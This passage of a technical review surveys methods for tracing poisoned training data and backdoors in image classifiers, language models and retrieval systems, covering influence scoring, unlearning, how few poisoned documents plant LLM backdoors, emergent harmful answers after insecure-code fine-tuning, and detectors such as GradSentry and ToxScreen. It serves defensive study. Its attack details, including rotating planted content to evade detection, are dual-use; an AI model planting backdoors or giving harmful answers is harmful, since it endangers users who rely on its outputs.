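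Contamination affected Keenan and colleagues' method less. The AUC of the class-based version fell from 0.997 to 0.988 when 1 percent of the comparison set carried the same trigger as the attack, and to 0.88 when 5 percent did. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect. But Keenan and colleagues contaminated only the comparison set. Bernstein and colleagues found that the separation between normal and memorised behaviour across a whole network broke down when they measured curvature on data that included wrong labels. Poison in the sampling set, which shapes the disturbances, could therefore do more damage than Keenan and colleagues measured.

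Operators can also use malicious inputs they have already caught. Keenan and colleagues suggest lowering the score of any new input that correlates with known bad examples. SAGE likewise uses a small verified set of clean and poisoned examples, which investigations of past incidents can supply.

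## Tracing a wrong decision to poisoned training data and removing it

An operator who has an input that the model got wrong and reason to suspect poisoning must then find the training records responsible. Ranking records by ordinary influence often works badly. Shan and colleagues tried it on a backdoored image classifier trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and got precision and recall below 69 percent. On a classifier trained on 1.3 million images, the calculation was still running after 15 days on four graphics processors.

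Because poisoned records usually work together and nobody can test every combination of records, researchers have looked for ways to find the whole group.

### Discarding the innocent records

Shan and colleagues search for poisoned records by elimination. They repeatedly cluster the training records and prune those that the error doesn't depend on, until only suspects remain. The first round also checks whether the error came from poisoning at all.

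To cluster records by how they affect the model, the software calculates the gradient of the loss each record would have if the right answer were "don't know", meaning an equal probability for every class. Records with similar gradients would move the parameters in similar directions if the model had to forget them. To save time, the software calculates gradients only for the network's final layer. The standard k-means algorithm then divides the records into two clusters.

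For pruning, write D for the full training set, C for one cluster and f for the model. The software makes the model forget C by training it further to minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in C} L(f(x), \text{don't know}) \; + \sum_{(x,y) \in D \setminus C} L(f(x), y).$$

The first sum pushes the model towards equal probabilities on the cluster, and the second preserves its usual outputs on everything else. The method then measures the misclassified input's loss against the wrong label. If that loss hasn't risen, the error didn't depend on the cluster, so the method rules out those records as suspects and divides the remaining ones again. It stops when it can't rule out any more.

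With the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, the loss on the misclassified inputs averaged 0.09, a probability of about 91 percent for the wrong label. Forgetting an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (about 98 percent), while forgetting a poisoned one raised it to 6.91 (about 0.1 percent).

Shan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the test. Suppose a share α of the training data is clean, so that training minimises αL_clean + (1 − α)L_poison, where the two losses are averages over clean and poisoned cases. Removing a cluster changes the clean share to α′ and the poison loss to L′_poison. Because each model is the best one for its own mixture,

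$$(\alpha - \alpha')\,(L_{\text{poison}} - L'_{\text{poison}}) \ge 0.$$

If the poison loss falls, α′ can't be larger than α. The remaining data then has at least as high a share of poison as before, so the search continues there. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible model for the true distribution of data. A version for finite datasets also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory.

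The researchers tested six attacks in nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 misclassified inputs for each. Precision was at least 98.4 percent and recall at least 96.8 percent in all nine. The BadNets case took about three rounds and 11 minutes. A clean-label attack on the same dataset took about 11 rounds, because its poisoned images lay closer to the clean ones. The slowest task, with 2.6 million photographs of faces, took about three and a half hours on one graphics processor.

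### Why small gradients hide poison

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, identify a reason why ordinary influence scores fail to reveal poisoned records. Most of these scores include the training record's gradient as a factor, which is tiny when the model already fits the record well. The model often fits poisoned records best because a trigger is easy to learn.

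In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers to tell frogs from airplanes. They added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" to 10,000 ordinary photographs. Classifiers trained without the zeros labelled new zeros almost at random, while those trained with them called every new zero an airplane, so the 150 zeros were responsible. Yet none of the four standard methods tested consistently put zeros among the five most influential records, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

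The remedy, renormalisation, divides each gradient by its length. Suppose the gradient for the wrong decision is (1, 0), a poisoned record's is (0.01, 0) and a clean record's is (0.5, 2). The dot products with the wrong decision's gradient are 0.01 for the poisoned record and 0.5 for the clean one, so the clean record ranks far higher. After renormalisation they are 1 and 0.24, so the poisoned record ranks first.

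Applied to the checkpoint version of TracIn, the remedy gives a score called gradient aggregated similarity (GAS). Up to a constant factor, it is

$$\text{GAS}(z) = \sum_t \eta_t \, \frac{\nabla L(z, \theta_t)^\top \nabla L(\text{case}, \theta_t)}{\|\nabla L(z, \theta_t)\| \; \|\nabla L(\text{case}, \theta_t)\|},$$

where the loss on the case uses the model's own answer. A high score means that training on z tended to push the model towards that answer. GAS ranked the zeros much better than any of the original methods did. A variant renormalises each layer separately, because a few layers can otherwise dominate. In one test, the first and last layers held 0.04 percent of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length.

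Analysts can use the same scores to find which input an attacker targeted. For a normal input, the scores of the training records roughly follow a bell curve. For a target, the poisoned records form a separate group far above the rest. For each suspicious input, the software subtracts the median score from each record's score, divides by a measure of spread that outliers can't easily distort, and takes the κ-th largest result, where κ is a small number the analyst chooses. The inputs with the highest values are the most likely targets. This worked almost perfectly on three of four attacks. On the fourth, a clean-label attack on a single image, the true target usually ranked first.

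To remove the attack, the software deletes every record whose score exceeds a cutoff, retrains the model and recalculates the scores. It repeats this until the model stops giving the wrong answer for the target. The table shows the results for GAS.

| Attack | Poisoned share of training data | Poisoned records removed | Clean records removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a speech recogniser | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
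| Backdoor in an image classifier | 1.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Poisoned text in a sentiment classifier | 0.07% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Clean-label poisoning of an image classifier | 0.2% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

Accuracy on clean test data changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. But Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that their method may fail if the attack uses fewer than κ records, or if poison makes up a large share of the data, such as 10 percent. In a large attack, the poisoned records are too common to look like outliers.

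### Changing the affected input

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start with one affected input and compare influence scores before and after changing it. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the influence of every training image on the wrong answer, using EK-FAC.
2. Replace the wrong label with a random one and alter the picture, for example by rotating, blurring or recolouring it. Calculate the influence scores again.
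3. Repeat the second step with several different alterations.
4. Flag each training image whose influence drops by more than a set amount under all, or nearly all, of the alterations.

Poisoned images support a specific link between the attacker's pattern and the attacker's label, and the alterations break that link. Suppose a poisoned image's score starts at 9 and is 1, −2, 0 and 2 after four alterations, while a clean image's score starts at 7 and is 1, 8, 6 and 3. With a threshold of 5, the poisoned image's score drops far enough all four times and the clean image's only once, so the software flags only the poisoned image. Li and colleagues call the consistent drop "influence collapse".

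The label and the picture both need to be changed. On CIFAR-10 with the BadNets patch, changing only the label found 97.5 percent of the poisoned images, but only 4 percent of the flagged images were poisoned. Changing only the picture raised precision to 14.4 percent but lowered recall to 68.9 percent. Changing both gave 17.6 percent precision and 99.1 percent recall. EK-FAC scores alone gave 2.8 percent precision and 67.1 percent recall.

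The main tests covered three attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. One attack was BadNets, another spread a faint pattern over the whole image, and the third was Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that makes the model misclassify one chosen image. Retraining without the flagged images brought the attack's success rate below 5 percent in all six combinations of attack and dataset. EK-FAC alone achieved this in three, and TRAK did no better.

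### Why the reported precision differs so much

Δ-Influence found about 496 of the 500 poisoned images among 50,000, a recall of 99.1 percent. Its precision was 17.6 percent, so it must have flagged about 2,800 images, including about 2,300 clean ones. Shan and colleagues' method would have flagged only about 25 clean images in its own BadNets test on CIFAR-10. The tests differed in several ways, including the share of poisoned data.

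| Method | Attack on CIFAR-10 | Poisoned share | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | BadNets | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Δ-Influence | BadNets | 1% | 17.6% | 99.1% |
| Shan and colleagues | Witches' Brew | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Δ-Influence | Witches' Brew | 1% | 3.3% | 19.4% |

The poisoning rate explains part of the gap in the BadNets results. Δ-Influence flagged about 4.7 percent of the clean images. If it flagged the same shares of clean and poisoned images in a dataset with 5,000 poisoned images, its precision would rise to about 70 percent. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, precision was 49 percent when Li and colleagues poisoned roughly 10 percent of the images with BadNets patches.

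The poisoning rate can't explain the Witches' Brew results, because both teams poisoned 1 percent of the data. A better clue comes from spectral signatures, a 2018 detector that both teams used for comparison. It finds the main direction in which a class's internal features vary and flags the images furthest along it. On BadNets with CIFAR-10, Shan and colleagues measured 95.3 percent precision and 92.4 percent recall for this detector, while Li and colleagues measured 3.6 percent precision and 88.3 percent recall.

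Even after adjusting for the poisoning rate, the second result would correspond to a precision of only about 29 percent. Since the same detector did much better in one set of experiments than in the other, differences in set-up probably also explain some of the gap between the tracing methods. The teams trained different networks, and Li and colleagues chose the detectors' thresholds by searching over a range of values. The teams may also have implemented the attacks differently.

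The figures therefore don't show how much better one tracing method is than the other. Li and colleagues compared their method with five others, but not with Shan and colleagues'. An investigator can compare the two by planting poisoned examples in training data at the suspected rate and testing both methods on them.

The two teams also had different aims. Shan and colleagues wanted evidence that could identify an attacker, which makes false positives dangerous. Li and colleagues wanted to repair the model, and removing 2,300 of 49,500 clean images barely affected its accuracy. A precision of 17 percent can therefore be good enough for repairing a model, although it is far too low to support an accusation.

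### Removing the poison and proving that it mattered

Suspected training examples become evidence when removing them changes the model's decision. Li and colleagues tested this on the Witches' Brew poisoning attack, where their method had found only 19.4 percent of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10. They retrained the model once without the images the method had flagged and once without the poisoned images it had missed.

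| Dataset | Poisoned images removed | Attack success after retraining | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The 19.4% that the method found | 0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | The 80.6% that it missed | 100% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | The 62.4% that the method found | 0% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | The 37.6% that it missed | 100% | 72.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the poisoned images they found accounted for nearly all of the attack's effect. Removing the images they missed clearly wasn't enough to stop the attack, but the comparison is flawed because, on CIFAR-10, the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean images, while the other set contained only poisoned ones. Removing so many clean images, perhaps including the ones most similar to the target, could have helped change the answer. Retraining without only the 97 flagged poisoned images, and then without only the 2,800 clean ones,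 would separate the two effects. The success rates may also rest on very few outcomes, because each attack has one target image and the results are averages over three random seeds.

Shan and colleagues found similar evidence that some poisoned records contribute little to an attack. In one attack, the trigger was a pair of eyeglasses in photographs of faces, and their method missed 2.9 percent of the poisoned photographs. When they repeated the attack without the missed photographs, its success rate fell by only 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 points when they left out the same number of poisoned photographs at random. Recall can therefore understate how much of an attack's effect a method has traced.

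Hammoudeh and Lowd delete records until the model no longer makes the original error, so their stopping rule guarantees the zero attack success rate they report on that input. The small number of clean records removed and the effect on other triggered inputs are more informative. After they cleaned the data using one target, the speech backdoor still worked on 4.7 percent of all targets, down from 100 percent, and the image backdoor on 11.9 percent, down from 90.5 percent. An operator who checks only the original input could therefore declare a backdoor gone when it still works on other triggered inputs.

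Retraining a large model from scratch may take too long, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that try to remove the effect of chosen records from an existing model. Li and colleagues ran five approaches with the same list of flagged images.

| Approach | How it treats the flagged records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Trains a new model on the remaining data | Removed the attack and kept accuracy |
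| Catastrophic forgetting | Continues training the old model on the remaining data | Similar results with less computation |
| SCRUB | Trains the model to do worse on the flagged records | Removed the attack but lost accuracy |
| Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) | Weakens the parameters most important to the flagged records | Removed the attack but lost accuracy |
| Bad teaching (BadT) | Trains the model to imitate an incompetent model on the flagged records | Failed to remove the attack |

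The difference comes mainly from the clean images on the list. Retraining and continued training leave them out, which does little harm when plenty of similar images remain, but SCRUB and SSD damage what the model learned from those images. Given the longer, less precise lists from three other detectors, SCRUB removed the attack but produced models that did no better than untrained ones.

Continued training is therefore a reasonable quick repair, provided the operator tests the result. It is weaker as proof that the suspected examples caused the error, because if the error remains, the analyst can't tell whether those examples weren't the cause or the unlearning failed.

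The operator also has to close the route by which the poison arrived, or the next training run may bring it back. Shan and colleagues give the examples of dropping an unreliable data supplier and securing a breached server.

### Starting from an affected input or a known poisoned record

An investigator may already have a poisoned training record, for example from a supplier's warning. The records with the most influence on it might be part of the same attack, so the investigator could search for them. Li and colleagues tested this approach with Witches' Brew.

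| Dataset | Starting point | Poisoned images found | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Affected input | 19.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Known poisoned image | 8.4% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Affected input | 62.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Known poisoned image | 84.0% | 0% |

Starting from a known poisoned image worked on CIFAR-100, and even found more of the others, but it failed completely on CIFAR-10. This is probably because the poisoned images all push the model towards the same error on the target but needn't have much effect on one another. In Witches' Brew, the attacker subtly alters the training images and doesn't change the target, so a poisoned image and the target share no visible pattern. With BadNets, the same patch appears in both, and Li and colleagues say a poisoned record can then work as a starting point.

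The investigator often won't know which kind of attack took place, so the affected input is the safer choice. It is also usually easier to find, because the attacker must eventually cause a visible error but can keep the poisoned records inconspicuous. A known poisoned record is still useful as a check, since a good list of suspected records should include it.

Tracing works better with several affected inputs than with one. In the Imagenette test with BadNets, using five affected inputs instead of one raised Δ-Influence's precision from 49 to 67 percent, while recall stayed at 100 percent. Using ten brought almost no further improvement. Combining inputs makes sense only if they come from the same attack. Witches' Brew targets a single input, so the investigator may never have a second affected input to use.

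### Tracing poison to contributors

Organisations that pool their data often need to know which contributor supplied poisoned data, but privacy rules may prevent anyone from inspecting individual records. In federated learning, for example, clients such as hospitals keep their own data and train a shared model by sending updates to its parameters. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) developed FLForensics, which traces a misclassified input to malicious clients, in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. They prove that it can separate malicious from honest clients under a formal definition of poisoning, and report that it worked on five standard datasets. They intend it for cases where defences during training fail, which happened often in their experiments when clients' data differed widely or many clients were malicious.

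Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, consider a different arrangement, in which several servers train a model on encrypted pieces of the contributors' data, so that no server sees any record in full. UTrace gives each contributor a score based on GAS. Averaging over all of a contributor's records would hide a small attack. If 5 of 5,000 records are poisoned, with GAS scores of 0.9, and the rest score zero, the average is only 0.0009. UTrace therefore averages only the k highest scores:

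$$s_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{z \in \text{top}_k(D_i)} \text{GAS}(z),$$

where D_i is contributor i's data. With k = 5, the score in this example is 0.9. If k is too large, a small attack disappears into the average. If k is 1, a single odd record can make an honest contributor look guilty.

An earlier system, Camel, makes the model forget each contributor's data in turn and checks whether the error goes away. This works when one contributor supplied all the poison. If two each supplied enough to cause the error, forgetting either one's data leaves the error in place, so Camel identifies neither. Rose and colleagues show that, in an idealised setting, even perfect unlearning fails this way. A record's GAS score at fixed parameters doesn't depend on how many copies of it exist, so both contributors would still get high scores.

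However, gradient similarity doesn't measure what would happen if a contributor's data were absent. To confirm the result, the analyst should retrain without any of the high-scoring contributors' data, then retrain with each contributor's data added back separately. If the error returns, that contributor supplied enough poison to cause it without the others.

UTrace can store compressed gradients during training, so investigators don't need contributors to supply their data again. This helps when a contributor has left the project or had to delete its records.

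### The risk of false accusation

Even a list with many false positives can identify a contributor if the poison is concentrated in that contributor's data. Suppose 100 contributors each supplied 500 of the 50,000 images in the BadNets test, and one of them supplied all 500 poisoned ones. At its 17.6 percent precision, Δ-Influence would flag about 496 of that contributor's images and an average of about 23 from each of the others.

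If 50 contributors had supplied ten poisoned images each, the method would flag about 33 images from each of them and about 23 from each honest contributor. Random variation alone would probably give one or two of the 50 honest contributors a count of 33 or more. The real risk would be higher, because false positives aren't spread randomly. A contributor who specialises in the kind of image that the attack affects may have many clean images flagged.

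UTrace addresses part of this problem by measuring the scores contributors get when a clean model makes ordinary errors. Rose and colleagues set the threshold so that only 0.1 percent of these errors would lead to an accusation. This calibration doesn't cover an honest contributor whose data happens to resemble the poison in a real attack.

Someone could also invent the incident. UTrace relies on people to report errors honestly, and Rose and colleagues warn that a malicious user could submit an input chosen to incriminate a particular contributor. Operators should confirm that the reported decision took place before they start tracing. Attackers can also plant records that make automatic cleaning delete too much good data, so Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest having a person review the case once deletions pass a set limit.

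In tests against attackers who knew how the tracing worked, Shan and colleagues' method kept precision and recall above 92 percent while the attack still succeeded, and the area under GAS's precision-recall curve fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

Correctly identifying the poisoned records doesn't show who poisoned them, because the supplier may have bought the records from someone else, collected them from a tampered website or had an account stolen.

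## Tracing a language model's behaviour to its training data

When a poisoned image classifier mislabels an image, the analyst can ask which training records made that label likely. If a language model becomes too willing to help with harmful requests, the analyst has to explain a pattern across many answers instead of a single label, because the model can phrase the same dangerous advice in thousands of ways.

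The training data is also harder to search, because a fine-tuning set can hold nearly a million examples and pretraining data can run to hundreds of billions of tokens. The examples responsible for a behaviour may also look harmless. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Luxi He and others fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful answers. Attempts to get harmful answers from the model then succeeded more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists or maths questions, so a reviewer looking for dangerous content would have passed them.

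### Building a target from examples

The analyst starts by collecting prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour and keeping the model's answers that clearly show it. For each of these answers, the software calculates the gradient of the loss, as if training the model on that answer. A training example with a similar gradient moves the parameters in a direction that makes the unwanted answers more likely. Each training example's score is the average similarity between its gradient and those of the collected answers.

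Harmful answers have other things in common besides harm, such as their subject, and a training example may match them for that reason alone. He's method reduces this problem by pairing each harmful answer with a safe answer to the same request. The score of a training example z is

$$g(z)^\top g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)^\top g_{\text{safe}},$$

where g(z) is the example's gradient and the other two are the average gradients of the harmful and safe answers. An example that resembles both sets equally scores zero.

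Averaging can also hide a behaviour that takes several forms. If two kinds of harmful answer have gradients that point in opposite directions, their average is close to zero and doesn't match the gradient of any training example. Clustering the target answers and comparing each training example with the nearest cluster avoids this.

### SimpleLoRIF

Reddy and colleagues developed SimpleLoRIF to score a whole fine-tuning set in this way. It uses the compressed gradients of LoRIF, which stores one column and one row for each layer. If u and v are the column and row for layer ℓ, the similarity between a training example z and a target answer t is

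$$s(z, t) = \sum_{\ell} \left( u_\ell(z)^\top u_\ell(t) \right) \left( v_\ell(z)^\top v_\ell(t) \right).$$

Each layer's term in the sum equals the dot product of the two approximate tables, but the software can compute it from the columns and rows without rebuilding the tables.

SimpleLoRIF leaves out LoRIF's curvature correction. Reddy and colleagues argue that they don't need it because they use the scores only to rank examples. That argument is incomplete, because leaving out the correction can change the ranking, as it did for Koh and Liang's images of digits. Removing the top-ranked examples and training again gives better evidence.

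The method also calculates gradients only for the last four transformer blocks, the layers closest to the output. Gradient calculations run backwards from the output and normally take about twice as long as running the model forwards. Stopping after four blocks avoids most of that work. Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks by testing how well the scores predicted which maths problems a model would newly solve after training. The AUC was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and using six or eight improved it little. They didn't repeat this comparison for harmful behaviour, where a different number might work better.

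Processing all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection, took 61 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors, or about 32 examples per second on each processor. Much of this speed came from using a small model, with 600 million parameters, to compute the gradients.

### From insecure code to harmful answers

Betley and others found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This is a hard test for attribution methods because the code and the answers share almost no words or topics.

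Reddy and colleagues used two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming and kept the clearly harmful answers as targets. They then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. The table gives the AUC for separating the two kinds of code.

| Model that supplied the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After, with its own harmful answers | After, with the other model's harmful answers |
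|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

The Mistral result shows that gradients can link training examples to behaviour on a very different subject. The Qwen result is much weaker, since an AUC of 0.604 means the secure example scores higher in about 40 percent of pairs. The test may also overstate how well the method works, because the models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. Some of the separation could therefore reflect whether the models had trained on an example instead of whether it had security flaws.

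Transfer between models was unreliable. When the Qwen model scored the code against Mistral's harmful answers, secure code usually ranked above insecure code (AUC 0.247). An analyst who removed the top-ranked examples would have deleted mostly secure code. Where possible, the gradients and the target answers should both come from the model under investigation.

### SafeTulu

To test removal, Reddy and colleagues used 43,469 unsafe answers from the public dataset SafeRLHF as their target. They removed the 20 percent of Tulu 3 that scored highest against these answers, about 188,000 examples, and called the remaining data SafeTulu. They fine-tuned four models on it and attacked them with GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request.

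For comparison, they trained the same models on all the data and on three other versions with 20 percent removed: at random, by a language model that rated each example's safety, and by He's method. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | All data | Random removal | Language-model judge | He's method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
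| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

Reddy and colleagues report that SafeTulu reduced attack success "by up to 22%". That is the relative reduction for the Qwen model, whose rate fell 10.7 percentage points, from 47.7 to 37.0 percent. The largest model's rate fell 4.7 points, but removing random examples alone lowered it by 2 points.

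SafeTulu also did best against an attack that leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation, though the reductions were smaller, between 3.0 and 6.7 points. Scores on tests of knowledge, maths and coding mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

These results are good evidence that the ranking is informative about groups of examples, but they don't show that any particular example was harmful. When Reddy and colleagues removed 40 percent of the data instead of 20, the attack success rate for Llama 3.2 1B went back up to 39.0 percent, slightly above its rate with all the data. The larger cut probably removed examples that made the model safer.

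The filter may have removed some of those even at 20 percent. It removed 39 percent of WildJailbreak, a part of Tulu 3 that includes harmful requests paired with refusals. One of the deleted examples was a plain refusal to help with illegal pornography. Its gradient may have resembled those of the unsafe answers because of its subject.

The other removed examples were more often failed attempts to run code, simple programming tasks and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and don't claim that such examples cause harm. They tested only one set of target answers and only general safety, so the method might work less well for a specific behaviour such as flattery.

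SafeTulu and the insecure-code test mostly concern unintended harm. Nobody designed the examples in Tulu 3 to weaken a model's safety, and the insecure code came from researchers studying a side effect of fine-tuning. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes another unplanned case, in which contaminated preference data (examples of which answers people prefer) gave the language model OLMo 2 an unwanted behaviour. The study ranked training examples by how closely the model's internal activations on them matched the behaviour, then confirmed the cause by retraining from scratch. An attacker, by contrast, can use only a few bad examples and make them hard to find.

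### How little poison is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor during pretraining. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt.

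The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens. In fine-tuning too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones an attacker needed.

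A behaviour more complex than producing gibberish might take more poisoned data. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

An attacker may need even fewer examples in a small fine-tuning set. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The attack makes a model mention something the attacker has chosen, such as Guatemala or the year 1997, whenever it does a particular task. In the main comparison, the task was writing a poem from a title. The task itself sets off the behaviour, so the attack needs no trigger phrase.

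Across 16 versions of the attack, an average of 38.8 percent of the poems contained the planted content. In 11 of the 12 models, the most effective version succeeded more than 70 percent of the time. Mentioning the planted word five times in each poisoned example roughly doubled the success rate compared with mentioning it once. The content appeared in only 0.47 percent of answers to other tasks, and scores on standard tests changed by about one percentage point, so someone who tested the model without asking for poems would probably not have noticed the attack.

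### Why small counts make ranking hard

Poisoned data is easier to find when there is a lot of it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones and reports precision of nearly 100 percent for its tracing method, which uses gradients of the model's internal representations. This is a clear improvement on older gradient methods, which had done badly on a similar task with 8 percent harmful examples. But 5 percent of the examples in the newer test were harmful, a far larger share than an attacker needs.

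Suppose an analyst accepts a precision of 10 percent, meaning that one flagged document in ten is poisoned. If the method finds all 250 poisoned documents, it can flag 2,500 documents in total, which a small team could read. The pretraining set for the 13-billion-parameter model had 260 billion tokens, or about 155 million documents if they average 1,680 tokens each, as the poisoned ones do. The method can flag only 2,250 of these 155 million clean documents, or about one in 69,000.

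| Training set | Poisoned or harmful items | Clean items | Share of clean items the method can flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples in a small fine-tuning set | 250 | 4,750 | 47% |
| Poisoned poems in a small fine-tuning set | 10 | 1,000 | 9% |
| A fine-tuning set as large as Tulu 3 | 250 | 939,093 | 0.24% |
| Pretraining data for a 13-billion-parameter model | 250 | about 155 million | 0.0015% |

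Even with a high AUC, many clean documents can rank above a poisoned one. The average number that do is (1 − AUC) times the number of clean documents. With an AUC of 0.99, about 1.5 million clean documents in the pretraining set would, on average, rank above a poisoned one.

Scores for single documents are also little help in tracing a backdoor of this kind, because removing any one of 250 similar documents changes almost nothing. The analyst doesn't have to find all 250, however. Removing 150 would leave 100, a number that did not create the backdoor in these experiments. But confirming that the backdoor was gone would require pretraining the model again.

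The analyst can use known facts about the attack to shorten the search. If the trigger is known, an ordinary text search will find every document that contains it. If the poison must have arrived after a certain date or through one supplier, the analyst needs to score only the documents that did.

### Filtering without a known behaviour

A developer who wants to screen data before training has no bad answers from which to build a target. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look for a sign of poison in each example's own gradient. They calculate the gradient for the model's output layer, which turns internal features into word probabilities, and break it down into separate directions. The strengths of the 16 strongest directions, σ₁ to σ₁₆, give the score

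$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 16} \sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_{16}}.$$

H is close to 0 if one direction dominates and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned examples to score higher, because each one has to train the model on both the normal task and the response to the trigger. GradSentry plots the scores of the whole dataset, looks for two peaks and flags every example above the dip between them.

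GradSentry found every poisoned example in tests on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four backdoor attacks. It did so at poisoning rates from 1 to 90 percent, and the backdoors had no effect after filtering. At a poisoning rate of 10 percent, more than 99 percent of the flagged examples were poisoned on two datasets, but only about 55 percent were on a third, WebQA. GradSentry must have flagged 8 to 10 percent of WebQA's clean examples, which is far too many for a large dataset with little poison.

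The tests also don't establish what the score detects. All four attacks added the same text to the answer, an invitation to click on a malicious link. The output-layer gradient is a sum with one term for each token of the answer, so a longer answer's gradient can spread over more directions. Clean answers to factual questions are often just a few words long, so GradSentry's score may partly reflect the added length. Mentioning Guatemala needn't make a poem longer, so the method might miss the attack in PoisonForge.

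### When the training data is unavailable

An outside auditor who has only the model can't score training examples, but can look for signs of poison in the model's behaviour. An auditor who knows which behaviour to look for can rank many candidate strings by how often each one produces that behaviour, as Hughes and colleagues did in ToxScreen. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

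Many strings other than the planted trigger can produce the behaviour. One Llama model complied with harmful requests about half the time when given a typical random string. For one Qwen model, 344 strings ranked above the true trigger. To separate triggers from such strings, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input and the parameters jointly affect an internal signal, such as the one associated with refusal. Planted triggers usually weakened this joint effect more than other strings did. They kept only the strings that reduced it to 80 percent or less of its normal strength, which removed most of the false positives and kept nearly all the triggers. The description of the method gives a cutoff of 70 percent, but the results use 80, so the separation may be less clean on a new model.

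The search may also find only the general subject of a trigger. In a model with a backdoor for phrases that refer to Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated the backdoor up to 97 percent of the time.

Sun and colleagues developed Localize-and-Detect for attacks like those in PoisonForge. The method compares the fine-tuned model with the original, and the auditor doesn't need to know the behaviour in advance. It identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models. Many of its failures were on weak attacks. Among the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60 percent of answers, it identified the right task for 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

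The method is less reliable when few examples are poisoned. With 10 poisoned examples, it detected 15 of 36 attacks even when Sun and colleagues specified which task to check. When they left the poisoned task off the list of candidates, it classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. An attacker can also avoid detection by rotating the planted content among several names, so that no single phrase appears often enough.

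The phrases it finds can help someone who does have the training data find the poisoned examples. In one model, the attacker had planted the names of Central American countries in poems, and the word that stood out most was "shiny". A text search for "shiny" would have found three of the 10 poisoned training examples and none of the 1,000 clean ones.

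## Tracing an answer to poisoned documents in retrieval systems and AI agents

A language model with clean training data can still give a false answer if a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system supplies it with a false document. The system's retriever turns the user's question into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for the stored texts, and picks the closest matches, often five.

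Leaving a text out and asking again takes only seconds. The hard part is choosing which texts to leave out.

### Two documents that support the same false answer

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant retrieves three pages about a drug. Page A gives the correct daily dose, 3 mg. An attacker planted pages B and C, which both give 30 mg, and the assistant repeats the false dose whenever its input includes at least one of them.

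| Pages the assistant sees | Answer |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 30 mg |
| B and C | 30 mg |
| A and C | 30 mg |
| A and B | 30 mg |
| B alone | 30 mg |
| C alone | 30 mg |
| A alone | 3 mg |
| None | No dose |

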